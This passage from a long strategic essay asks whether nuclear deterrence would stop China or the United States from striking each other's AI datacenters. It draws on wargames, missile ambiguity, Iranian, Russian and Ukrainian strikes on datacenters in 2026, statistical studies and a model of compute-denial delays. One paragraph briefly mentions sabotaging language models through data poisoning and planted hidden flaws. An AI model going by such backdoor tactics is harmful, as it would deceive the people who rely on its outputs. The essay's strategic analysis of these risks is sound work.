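The game suggests that American leaders would not fire at once if the loss of a datacenter made them fear for their nuclear command. But they might loosen their control over the weapons, and a later mistake could then start a war. The results also suggest that a government with AI that is very good at hacking might trust it too much and attempt a disarming strike.

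The game has limits. The 21 percent is only about six of the roughly 29 teams in a group. The teams had no live opponent, and only 16 percent of players had nuclear expertise. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than any real one was likely to be. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that nobody has seen cyber operations in a military crisis between equally matched nuclear powers, and finds no basis in the research for assuming that they would be safe.

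### Missiles that might be nuclear

Satellites and radars can detect a ballistic missile and estimate where it will land, but they can't show whether its warhead is nuclear. If China fired a conventional missile at an American datacenter, the president might have to decide how to respond before knowing it was conventional.

Delaney thinks this would make China especially reluctant to use missiles. He doubts that China could use its DF-41 or DF-5B intercontinental missiles in a way that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. He wrote this before the United States disclosed that China had a conventional missile that could reach the American mainland.

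That disclosure came in December 2025, in the Pentagon's latest assessment of China's forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025). It lists the DF-27 as a conventional intercontinental missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. Erickson (2025) notes in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* that this range covers Alaska, Hawaii and part of the US mainland, and that no other country is publicly known to have a conventional intercontinental missile in service.

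The DF-27 can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so the Americans would still have to guess which was coming. Erickson warns that China's practice of fitting both kinds of warhead to the same family of missiles could lead to misinterpretation in a crisis.

A president would have good reason to wait before retaliating. A handful of missiles could not destroy the American submarines at sea, so the president could still retaliate after the missiles landed. But their small number would not prove that they were conventional. Delaney's list of Chinese options includes nuclear explosions high above the United States, which could wreck electronics over a wide area and would need only a few warheads.

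China could reduce the risk by telling the Americans what it had fired, if they believed it. The two countries have done little to prepare for such a message. According to the Pentagon, China notified the United States and several other countries before it tested an intercontinental missile in September 2024. American officials welcomed this and asked for a regular arrangement, but China showed no interest. A warning before a real attack would also give the victim time to evacuate the site and prepare a response.

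### Conventional reach

For now, China could threaten the north-western corner of the US mainland with conventional ballistic missiles, but not most of the American AI industry. Its DF-27 is called an intercontinental missile, but Colossus 2, in Memphis, is more than 9,500 kilometres from the nearest Chinese territory, well beyond the missile's stated range. Most of the other large American sites named so far, in states such as Texas and Iowa, are also too far away. China could bring shorter-range weapons closer by sea, but its ships and submarines would have to cross an ocean that the US Navy watches closely.

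The United States has no conventional intercontinental missile. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some submarine missiles, but Congress refused to fund the plan, largely because Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. The United States would instead use long-range bombers, and cruise missiles launched from aircraft, ships and submarines. In June 2025 American bombers flew from Missouri to attack nuclear sites in Iran and returned home. China has much stronger air defences than Iran, and its largest known AI datacenter is inland, but the United States could probably hit a few such datacenters in a surprise attack.

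A longer campaign would be harder. From 1987 to 2019, a treaty with Moscow barred the United States from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. China was not a party to the treaty and built the world's largest force of such missiles. By some estimates that Erickson cites, China has about seven conventional ballistic missiles for every nuclear one. It could use the conventional ones against the bases in Japan and Guam that American aircraft would need. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) warns that the United States has used up so many weapons that it can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The shortage would hardly affect a raid on a few datacenters, but it would matter in any war that followed.

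The United States has better conventional options for attacking a rival's datacenters, but China has more reason to attack. American attacks would also be easier to misread, because the bombers can carry nuclear weapons and Huawei's large datacenter is in the same region as one of China's missile silo fields. Because China's arsenal is smaller, its leaders would also be less confident that they could wait and retaliate later.

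### Datacenters entangled with nuclear command

A victim that knew a missile was conventional could still misjudge the purpose of the attack. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the underlying problem entanglement. In a 2018 article, *Escalation through Entanglement*, he pointed out that some American warning and communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy might attack them to win a conventional battle, and the Americans might think the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike.

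Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes further dangers. The victim might mistake spying for an attack, or malware might spread accidentally from an ordinary military network to a nuclear one. Either could convince a government that it was about to lose its nuclear forces and had to use them quickly. A hacker who meant only to disrupt a training run could cause the same alarm if the malware reached a military customer of the same datacenter.

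AI is making this kind of overlap more common. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the American military uses an AI system called Maven to help choose targets in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia and China are adopting similar systems. These systems need datacenters and tend to work better when they combine secret military data with commercial data. An enemy in a conventional war would therefore have an ordinary military reason to attack datacenters, whatever it thought about superintelligence.

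An attack on a datacenter that supported only conventional targeting would not by itself threaten America's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The danger is that American leaders might not know for some hours that this ability was intact. Cloud companies move work between sites, so even the datacenter's owner might need time to work out which military services had failed. Moving work also limits the damage, because another site can often take over.

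The risk of nuclear escalation therefore depends heavily on how the network is designed. Schneider (2026) argues that a few highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while entanglement and complexity make inadvertent escalation more likely. A commercial datacenter with no connection to nuclear command would pose neither problem, but neither China nor the United States can check the other's promise that a site is purely civilian.

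In an attack on one datacenter, entanglement with nuclear command probably adds less risk than doubt about whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead, because commanders could soon confirm that the rest of their nuclear command system still worked. The risk would be much greater if several datacenters failed at the same time as a communications satellite or part of the power grid, because a disarming attack might begin that way.

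### Deniable attacks

These differences suggest that nuclear deterrence would change the kind of attack states choose more than it would prevent attacks. The U.S. Army's *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence* applies the stability-instability paradox to hacking and concludes that nuclear stalemate allows cyber threats to multiply. It notes that American cyber forces operate constantly, mostly against nuclear-armed states. So nuclear weapons don't prevent hacking, though most hacking does far less harm than disabling a large datacenter would.

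Secrecy can make an otherwise foolish attack worthwhile. In the earlier example with invented numbers, China gained 1.8 by destroying one datacenter and lost 2 through conventional retaliation and reduced trade. If China could do the same damage covertly and would suffer those losses only if the Americans traced the attack, sabotage would be worthwhile unless the chance of being traced was above 90 percent.

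China might not want to stay hidden, however. If it wanted the Americans to stop their project, they would have to know who was attacking them and why. Announcing the capability beforehand would not work well either, because the victim could then fix the weakness, as War on the Rocks notes. Covert sabotage is therefore better for delaying a rival than for coercing one.

The main objection is that such attacks may achieve little. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue that the effects of cyberattacks are uncertain and often fairly limited, and that victims will therefore rarely respond with military force. AI companies save copies of a model during training, so they can restore one from before the damage. Sabotage subtle enough to go unnoticed may do too little damage to matter. Because training results are unpredictable, the attacker also may not know whether it has succeeded.

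Sabotage of AI might have a greater effect than past cyberattacks. Help Net Security cites research that found the number of bad examples needed to corrupt a language model hardly increased with the size of its training data. Delaney notes that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the United States hesitate to trust them in weapons. A false claim would take almost no effort, but China would lose its deniability by making it.

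An attacker could also repeat small operations until they added up to a serious delay, but each would give the Americans another chance to trace it. With a 20 percent chance each time, they would have a 67 percent chance of tracing at least one of five. They would probably also improve their security after the first.

The objection is therefore strong against the claim that quiet sabotage could stop a determined superpower from building advanced AI. It is weaker if the attacker only needs to delay its rival by a few months, to catch up or to protect its own nuclear forces. If sabotage failed, some governments would accept the failure, but one that expected to be disarmed might turn to more violent attacks. Better computer security could therefore prevent most sabotage and still make a missile strike somewhat more likely.

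## Attacks already made on datacenters and on nuclear powers

Three states bombed datacenters in 2026. Iran began attacking Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March, Russia attacked Ukrainian sites in September, and Ukraine attacked Russian ones in October. No nuclear power is publicly known to have bombed a datacenter inside another, so these attacks can help answer only narrower questions than whether nuclear deterrence prevents such an attack.

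| Attack | Did the attacker have nuclear weapons? | Where were the datacenters? | What the attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Amazon | No | In Gulf states that host American forces | Whether American nuclear weapons protect an American company's property abroad |
| Russia on Ukrainian firms | Yes | In a state without nuclear weapons | Whether a nuclear power thinks datacenters are worth bombing |
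| Ukraine on Yandex and Sberbank | No | Inside a nuclear power | Whether a nuclear arsenal protects compute at home |

When nuclear powers have fought each other, they have attacked other things, such as air bases and mountain posts.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states with missiles and drones. On 1 March, drones hit two datacenters in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies datacenters, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

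The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which have separate power, cooling and networks so the region can keep running if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Several large banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions.

*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Iran's Fars News Agency as saying that Iran attacked the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". This explanation is plausible, because American forces do use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. But nobody has shown that the strikes affected any military computing, and an Air Force contractor said the military keeps its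 more sensitive cloud work in datacenters inside the United States. Iran's explanation also covers only the Bahrain site, where the drone missed, and not the sites in the Emirates, which were hit directly.

The attacks on Bahrain continued. On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of its armed forces, threatened American technology companies across the region. They struck Amazon in Bahrain the next day, according to Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. This time they called the strike retaliation for the assassination of Iranians, and their first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). A second zone failed in April and took the whole Bahrain region offline. Amazon blamed "the ongoing conflict" in a short statement that did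 not mention Iran.

The two sides signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but fighting resumed in July. On 21 July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reports that they were responding to an American air strike on a nuclear power station that Iran was building at Darkhovin. The claim was unconfirmed when Altawell (2026) reported it in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. If the claim was true, the missiles hit an Amazon cloud region that had been out of service since April.

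On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates, according to two updates quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* adds that most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the region failed, as AWS had been urging since March. So most of them kept their data, though Bahrain had no AWS service for months.

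There is no sign that the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons over the datacenters. It was already bombing Iran, and no defence treaty obliged it to retaliate for attacks on a company's buildings in the Gulf. American nuclear weapons did not protect the datacenters, but this is a weak test of deterrence. Two nuclear powers were already attacking Iran, and Iran was also firing at American military bases, so it was unlikely to spare American servers.

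### The threat to Stargate

In early April the Revolutionary Guards threatened a much bigger target, Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI datacenter that OpenAI and its partners are building near Abu Dhabi. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt, a little less than Colossus 2 has now. *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (Thubron, 2026) describes a video that zooms in on an apparently empty patch of desert and then shows the site in night vision. An Iranian spokesman promised "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and computing facilities with American shareholders if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that this was the first time Iran had singled out the site by name.

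Iran did not carry out the threat, and it is hard to tell why. The site was unfinished, with only the first 200 megawatts due to open in 2026, so there was less to destroy than the threat implied. It is also close to Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops. After the Americans bombed the unfinished power station at Darkhovin, the Guards said they had hit Amazon in Bahrain and left Stargate alone. American nuclear weapons do not obviously explain this restraint, since they had not stopped Iran from hitting Amazon in the same country as Stargate.

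The war still changed the builders' plans. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the Emirates will probably split the five-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate across several sites. Officials are also considering air defences and underground buildings. They began the review soon after the first attacks on the Gulf, so the video was not the main cause.

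### Russian and Ukrainian attacks on datacenters

Russia attacked at least six Ukrainian datacenters and the infrastructure of two telephone companies in September 2026. Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026) reports that a strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line connections for about 100,000 households around Kyiv. The attacks were part of a wider bombardment that also hit the power grid, transport and homes. Some datacenters suspended work, and Ukraine began moving digital equipment underground. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so the attacks are not evidence about deterrence between nuclear powers, but they do suggest that the Russian armed forces consider ordinary commercial datacenters worth attacking with missiles.

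Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, a Russian company that develops AI and runs the country's main search engine, a cloud business and a large taxi service. Drones hit its datacenters at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Yandex shut down Sasovo and Vladimir completely and lost several sections of Kaluga. The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* puts the Vladimir site at 40 to 50 megawatts. The damage disrupted Yandex's AI services, banking apps and shops, some of them in neighbouring countries.

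President Volodymyr Zelensky called the strikes a "mirror-like" response to Russia's, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Vesti.bg's *Украински дронове парализираха „руския Google* (2026) reports that his government also had a longer-term aim: to hit businesses that earn money for Russia's war and force Russia to spend resources on repairs. Neither reason had much to do with preventing Russia from building advanced AI.

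Yandex trained its language model on three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir, and has not said whether they survived. The Russian-language science publication T-invariant concluded that all three were out of action, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which carried soot from the fires into the racks. Cleaning the racks could take half a year, and sanctions would make it hard to replace any ruined Nvidia chips. But Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other Russian sites, as Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026) reports.

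On 14 October Ukrainian drones hit a datacenter that the state bank Sberbank was building at Balakovo, in south-western Russia. The bank confirmed the attack, but said its services were working normally. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia* notes that some customers reported problems, and that the Ukrainian authorities did not comment. One person died in the wider attack on the city, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center, under construction*. Four days later Ukraine attacked a datacenter in St Petersburg that served the social network VKontakte.

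The datacenter at Balakovo was to be Russia's largest, with a planned capacity of 82 megawatts, according to Gândul's *Cel mai mare centru de date din Rusia a fost atacat*. That is about 7 percent of Colossus 2's present capacity. The site is next to a nuclear power station, so a stray drone could have caused a far worse crisis than the loss of servers.

The Russian government played down the attacks. On 13 October the Kremlin's spokesman called Yandex "strong and powerful" and said the government was discussing its difficulties (CNA, *Kremlin says the government is discussing Yandex's problems after Ukrainian strikes*). President Vladimir Putin said soon afterwards that Ukraine had started the attacks on datacenters and that Russia was already hitting Ukrainian ones in return. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega points out that Russia had attacked Ukrainian datacenters first.

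Neither man appears to have made a nuclear threat over the datacenters, although Russia's published conditions for nuclear use include large numbers of drones crossing its border. Russia's defence ministry said it shot down 479 drones on the night of the Vladimir strike. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, wrote on 23 November that Ukraine and NATO countries had already created situations in which Russia could formally consider a nuclear strike. But he was writing about the whole war, and TASS's *NATO, Ukraine creating threats to nuclear security, NPT* quotes him as seeing no "immediate necessity" for one so far. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks such statements are meant to frighten Western governments into restraining Ukraine. According to the Ukrainian news site 24tv, the institute also thinks that years of Ukrainian strikes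 inside Russia have not made nuclear use more likely.

Russia's nuclear arsenal, the world's largest, did not stop Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, from striking Yandex's datacenters. But Ukraine had unusually little to fear from adding datacenters to its targets. Russia had already been bombing Ukraine for more than four years, and had not responded with nuclear weapons when Ukraine hit its refineries, warehouses and airfields. Russia also had plenty of conventional ways to retaliate. A Chinese strike on a datacenter in Tennessee in peacetime would start a war, rather than widen an existing one as Ukraine's strikes did.

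Russia was more careful about datacenters in NATO countries. Amazon stores more than 15 petabytes of data for over 60 Ukrainian institutions, and Mint (2026) reports that Ukrainian companies have used servers in the European Union as backups. Russia had much the same motive to destroy these as the ones in Kyiv, but it has apparently not bombed any datacenter in the EU. The most likely reason is fear of war with NATO, which is protected by American, British and French nuclear weapons. NATO's conventional forces may also have deterred Russia, as may the fact that bombing a datacenter would have hit other customers' data along with Ukraine's.

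### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani soldiers secretly crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied mountain posts above the Indian town of Kargil. Pakistan claimed the men were Kashmiri militants. India discovered them in May 1999 and spent more than two months driving them out with infantry, artillery and aircraft.

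India attacked the occupied heights but not Pakistan itself. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee forbade the air force to cross the Line of Control, even though the restriction made its attacks harder and it lost two fighters and a helicopter. The army did not open a second front elsewhere on the border, although India had done so in the 1965 war. In late May Pakistan's foreign secretary warned that his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territory. President Bill Clinton pressed Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw, and Sharif agreed on 4 July.

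Nuclear weapons probably encouraged the attack and also helped to contain it. The Pakistani generals who planned it seem to have assumed that India would not dare to widen the war, an example of the stability-instability paradox. They were right, but they still lost the posts. India also held back because it wanted foreign governments to see Pakistan as the aggressor, and Clinton might have been less helpful if Indian troops had invaded.

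Kargil suggests that a state sabotaging a datacenter might not be able to deny it for long. Pakistan claimed that the fighters at Kargil were militants, but this was soon exposed as false, partly because India intercepted a telephone call between two Pakistani generals. India retaliated against the soldiers it could reach in the mountains, but refused to attack Pakistan's own territory. Retaliating against hackers would require such an attack, because they would be working from inside the attacking state.

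### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India was less cautious in 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near the Kashmiri town of Pahalgam. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at nine sites that it said militants used, including sites in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. It said it had hit no Pakistani military facilities and did not want to escalate.

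The fighting escalated anyway. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft that day, and over the next three days both sides sent large numbers of drones. On 10 May India hit several of Pakistan's main air bases, and Pakistan fired missiles at Indian bases. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day, after urgent calls from American officials. The four days of fighting killed several dozen people.

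Neither India nor Pakistan invaded, bombed the other's cities indiscriminately or, as far as anyone knows, attacked a datacenter. India denied hitting the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is thought to store nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no release of radiation in Pakistan. But India hit Nur Khan, an air base close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that his country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for that base carried a nuclear warhead.

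Pakistani officers waited, and the missile was conventional. So a nuclear power has fired missiles at important sites deep inside another without starting a nuclear war, even though one target was beside the other country's nuclear headquarters. That weakens the argument that any missile strike on a datacenter would be too dangerous to attempt. But this is only one case, and Sanaullah's account suggests that the margin for error was small. Both governments could also claim success and stop, whereas a state that attacked datacenters to hold back a rival's AI might have to keep attacking as the rival rebuilt.

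Pakistan's nuclear threats were more restrained than in some earlier crises. Reports on 10 May said its prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear arsenal, but the defence minister denied that a meeting was planned. Two days later Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said the country would no longer tolerate "nuclear blackmail". If Indian leaders conclude that they can safely hit Pakistan's air bases, they may start the next crisis at a higher level of violence.

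### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, June 2025

Ukraine has attacked Russia's nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025 its security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, in an operation called Spider's Web. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought the number was closer to 20, with about ten destroyed.

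Some of these aircraft were Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Ukraine attacked them because Russia was using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. The attack did not damage Russia's submarines or land-based missiles, so Russia's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack was almost unchanged. A year earlier, Ukrainian drones had damaged a Russian radar at Armavir that detects incoming missiles. That attack worried American officials more, because losing several such radars could leave Russia unable to detect some incoming missiles.

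Putin told President Trump by phone that Russia would have to respond to the attack on its bombers, and Russia responded with heavy conventional bombing. The attack on the bombers came as close as any has to meeting Russia's published condition for using nuclear weapons over attacks on infrastructure that its nuclear forces need. Putin evidently judged that losing ten bombers did not come close to disabling those forces.

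The bombers had both conventional and nuclear roles, as a datacenter that did military work might. Russia treated their loss as part of the conventional war, which suggests that leaders can recognise a limited motive even when the target has a nuclear role. The motive was easier to recognise in this case because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so nobody in Moscow could mistake the drones for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear first strike. If American drones had destroyed the same aircraft, Russian commanders would immediately have had to consider whether a first strike had begun.

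### Statistical studies of nuclear weapons and war

Political scientists have also looked for the effects of nuclear weapons in large datasets. They usually record whether each pair of states fought in each year, and how seriously. They then compare pairs in which both states, one or neither had nuclear weapons, while allowing for other differences such as distance, trade and type of government.

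In a 2009 article, *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Robert Rauchhaus found that two nuclear powers were far less likely than other pairs of states to fight a war, but more likely to have disputes short of war. If only one state had nuclear weapons, both disputes and wars were more likely. Rauchhaus took this as support for the stability-instability paradox. Applied to datacenters, his results would suggest that nuclear powers are unlikely to bomb dozens of each other's sites but might well damage one or two.

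Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller disputed most of this in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They pointed out that the earlier estimates made a pair of nuclear powers about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, which nobody could believe. The trouble comes from counting very rare events. The odds of war for nuclear pairs, compared with other pairs, are

(a / b) / (c / d),

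where a is the number of years in which a nuclear pair fought a war and b the number in which it did not, and c and d are the same numbers for other pairs. If a is zero, the ratio is zero. A standard statistical model works with the logarithm of that ratio, which is then minus infinity, and software that looks for the best estimate can stop at any absurdly large number.

Bell and Miller used methods better suited to rare events and found no significant difference between pairs of nuclear states and other pairs, either in wars or in smaller disputes. They did find more small disputes when only one side had nuclear weapons, and thought the likely reason was that states take on wider interests after acquiring them. The data are too limited to show an effect of nuclear weapons on war, which does not prove that there is none.

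Nuclear powers have fought either one war with each other or none, depending on which death toll is used for the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. The Correlates of War project, a standard source for these studies, counts a conflict as a war if at least 1,000 soldiers die in battle, and it includes Kargil. But India's official count of its dead is 527 and Pakistan's army has listed 453, for a total of 980, just under the threshold. Most other estimates of Pakistan's losses are higher.

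A rough calculation shows how little can be learned from one war about how often nuclear rivals fight. Six pairs of nuclear powers have been serious rivals: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, China with Russia and India, and India with Pakistan. Counting from the year in which both states in each pair had tested a bomb, and from 1998 for India, these pairs have had about 277 years of rivalry in total. One war in that time gives an average of one every 277 years, but if every year carried the same independent risk, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from one war every 50 years to one every 11,000 years. A rate of one war every 50 years would be a serious danger to any pair of rivals over several decades.

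The comparison between pairs of states is also distorted because states tend to build nuclear weapons when they already have dangerous enemies. This can make the weapons seem less effective at preventing war than they are. The United States, Britain and France distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because they are allies and would not fight each other even without nuclear weapons.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, studies coercion rather than war, and supports their earlier finding that nuclear weapons do little to help states extract concessions. In more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, nuclear powers succeeded no more often than other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann also studied territorial disputes and individual nuclear crises, and found similar results. They concluded that nuclear weapons are useful for defence but of little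 use for coercion, because few people believe that a state would use them merely to get its way, and using them would have severe consequences for that state.

If they are right, China could not use the threat of nuclear war to make the United States stop training a model, though it could use the same arsenal to deter an invasion. A threat to retaliate for bombed datacenters is defensive, so it should be easier to believe. Matthew Kroenig's findings on larger arsenals point to the opposite conclusion, but he studied crises between nuclear powers, while much of the book's data concerns threats against states without nuclear weapons. Neither set of cases contains many disputes like one between the United States and China.

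### Why these cases are a poor guide to superintelligence

The states that bombed datacenters in 2026 said they did so for retaliation, military advantage and economic damage. None acted out of fear of what an AI system might become. None of the sites held anything close to the most advanced AI, except an unfinished one that Iran threatened but did not attack. If a state feared losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the stakes would be higher for both sides.

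The lack of attacks between the United States and China is not much evidence that deterrence works either. Suppose someone gives an even chance that nuclear deterrence would prevent such attacks. The chance of seeing none so far might be 99 percent if it would, and still 95 percent if it would not, because neither state has yet had much reason to attack. Seeing none should raise that person's confidence in deterrence only from 50 to 51 percent. Any sabotage that stayed secret would also be missing from the count.

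The attacks that took place are a biased sample, because Ukraine and India chose targets they thought they could hit without provoking a nuclear response. So far they have been right. Larger attacks, or attacks on more sensitive targets, could be much more dangerous than this record suggests.

The closest precedent may be the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to make nuclear missiles useless, which President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. A similar fear might lead China to attack American datacenters. The Soviet Union had a large second-strike force, unlike China when American and Soviet officials considered attacking its nuclear programme in the 1960s. The Soviet Union did not bomb the American laboratories, but protested, sought limits on space weapons through negotiation, and studied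 cheap ways to get its missiles past the defences.

Soviet leaders had time to do this because a working shield was decades away, if it was possible at all. Their scientists advised them that decoys and extra warheads could defeat it for far less than the shield would cost. Chinese leaders who believed that an AI system might find most of their missile launchers within a year could not count on having that much time, and their scientists might not know how to defeat the system.

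## How much delay a strike on compute would buy

Chinese leaders who thought American AI would soon find China's missile launchers might attack datacenters just to gain time. Even without American retaliation, the attack would be pointless if American companies recovered before China could make use of the delay.

In a 2026 model, *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?*, Felix Choussat estimated that even extensive attacks on compute would delay superintelligence by only about one to five years. When the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, none of his scenarios produced a delay of more than three years. According to AI Frontiers, Choussat has joined the Center for AI Safety, the research group that Hendrycks directs.

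### How the model works

Choussat starts with a milestone, such as an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, or superintelligence. He takes both the milestones and the amount of computation needed to train a model that reaches them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The attacker tries to keep the victim from training such a model for as long as possible.

The model measures computation as effective compute, which counts improvements in software as if they were extra chips. Effective compute is C × A, where C is the computation a country's chips can do and A is the efficiency of its algorithms. If a country lost half its chips but developed algorithms that could train equally good models with half the computation, its effective compute would be unchanged.

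The model uses three forecasts. The first, by Romeo Dean, covers the growth of the world's computing hardware. The second, which Choussat bases on Epoch AI's data, divides that hardware between countries and between sites of different sizes. The third, from the AI Futures Project, covers how fast software improves when researchers have more compute for experiments. Data on China are sparse, so Choussat starts from an outside estimate that it has 14 percent of the world's compute. He lowers this to 9 percent by the date of the attack because he assumes the United States will partly cut off China's access to chips through imports, smuggling and renting abroad.

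Choussat models an attack by removing chips from the forecast, and measures the delay as the extra time the victim then needs to reach the milestone. The scenarios differ in how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also attacks the chip supply chain, whether it keeps attacking, and whether the victim gives its remaining chips to one company.

### Minimal, medium and maximal strikes

In the minimal scenarios, the attacker hits either the largest datacenters or the chip supply chain. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's present compute barely changes when it reaches superintelligence. Attacking the supply chain can cause a delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early.

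The medium scenario combines the two. The longest possible delay hardly increases, but the attack stays useful until later in the race. In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the victim's compute and then 90 percent of whatever the victim adds each month. This works much better, because each further loss causes more delay as the victim's compute approaches zero.

A simple example with invented numbers shows where these differences come from. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and would normally double its stock every year. An attack on its datacenters destroys 90 units, and an attack on the factories cuts the supply of new chips by 90 percent for three years.

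| Years after the attack | No attack | Datacenters only | Factories only | Both | Both, with repeated strikes on new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 110 | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 130 | 40 | 13 |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 170 | 80 | 17 |

A country that lost only its datacenters would regain its previous amount of compute in about 11 months. After three years it would have 89 percent of the compute it would have had without the attack, because most of those chips would be made afterward. An attack on its chip factories alone would not reduce its compute on the first day, but by the third year the country would have only about a fifth of what it would otherwise have had.

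### Pooling what survives

The victim can also make better use of the chips it has left. Several companies normally share a country's compute, and each uses much of its share to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take over the surviving chips and give them to the leading AI company. Choussat assumes this company would receive nine-tenths of both the surviving chips and all new ones, and would use them entirely for AI research.

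Suppose the leading company owns a quarter of the country's compute, a share invented for this example. In Choussat's model, serving customers takes up 37 percent of the leading company's compute, so its research uses about 16 percent of the national total. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of the country's compute and the company received nine-tenths of what survived for research, it would have 9 percent of the original total. The country's most important project would then have lost only a little over two-fifths of its compute. If the attack destroyed just half of the country's compute, the same allocation would give the company 45 percent of the original total, nearly three times what its research had used before.

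In Choussat's model, pooling compute nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. The minimal strikes on the supply chain can backfire, becoming what he calls "involuntary industrial policy". For example, China might blockade Taiwan to cut off American chip supplies and frighten the US government into giving its best company more compute than the company would otherwise have had.

The United States could pool its compute without being attacked, but it would have to shut down services that more than a billion people use, which would be much easier to justify after an attack on American soil. China may pool its compute before any attack. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects it to concentrate its chips in very large clusters so that at least one Chinese company can nearly match the American ones. A country that had already pooled its compute would have little left to pool after an attack,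 so the attack would set it back further than a country that had not.

Yandex quickly moved most of its important cloud services after the Ukrainian strikes, but it reportedly lost the use of its training supercomputers. An attacker worried about superintelligence would want to stop training in particular.

### Software progress

An attack on datacenters does not destroy what researchers already know. Language models once read text one word at a time, which left many chips idle. The transformer, a design introduced in 2017, processes all the words in a passage together. According to the essay *how powerful ais get cheap*, this change probably increased effective compute more than sevenfold, enough to make up for losing six-sevenths of a country's chips.

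Software may improve much faster once AI does the research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI took over all the research at an AI company. Destroying 90 percent of the chips would reduce effective compute tenfold. If growth were steady at that rate, better software would make up for the loss in two months.

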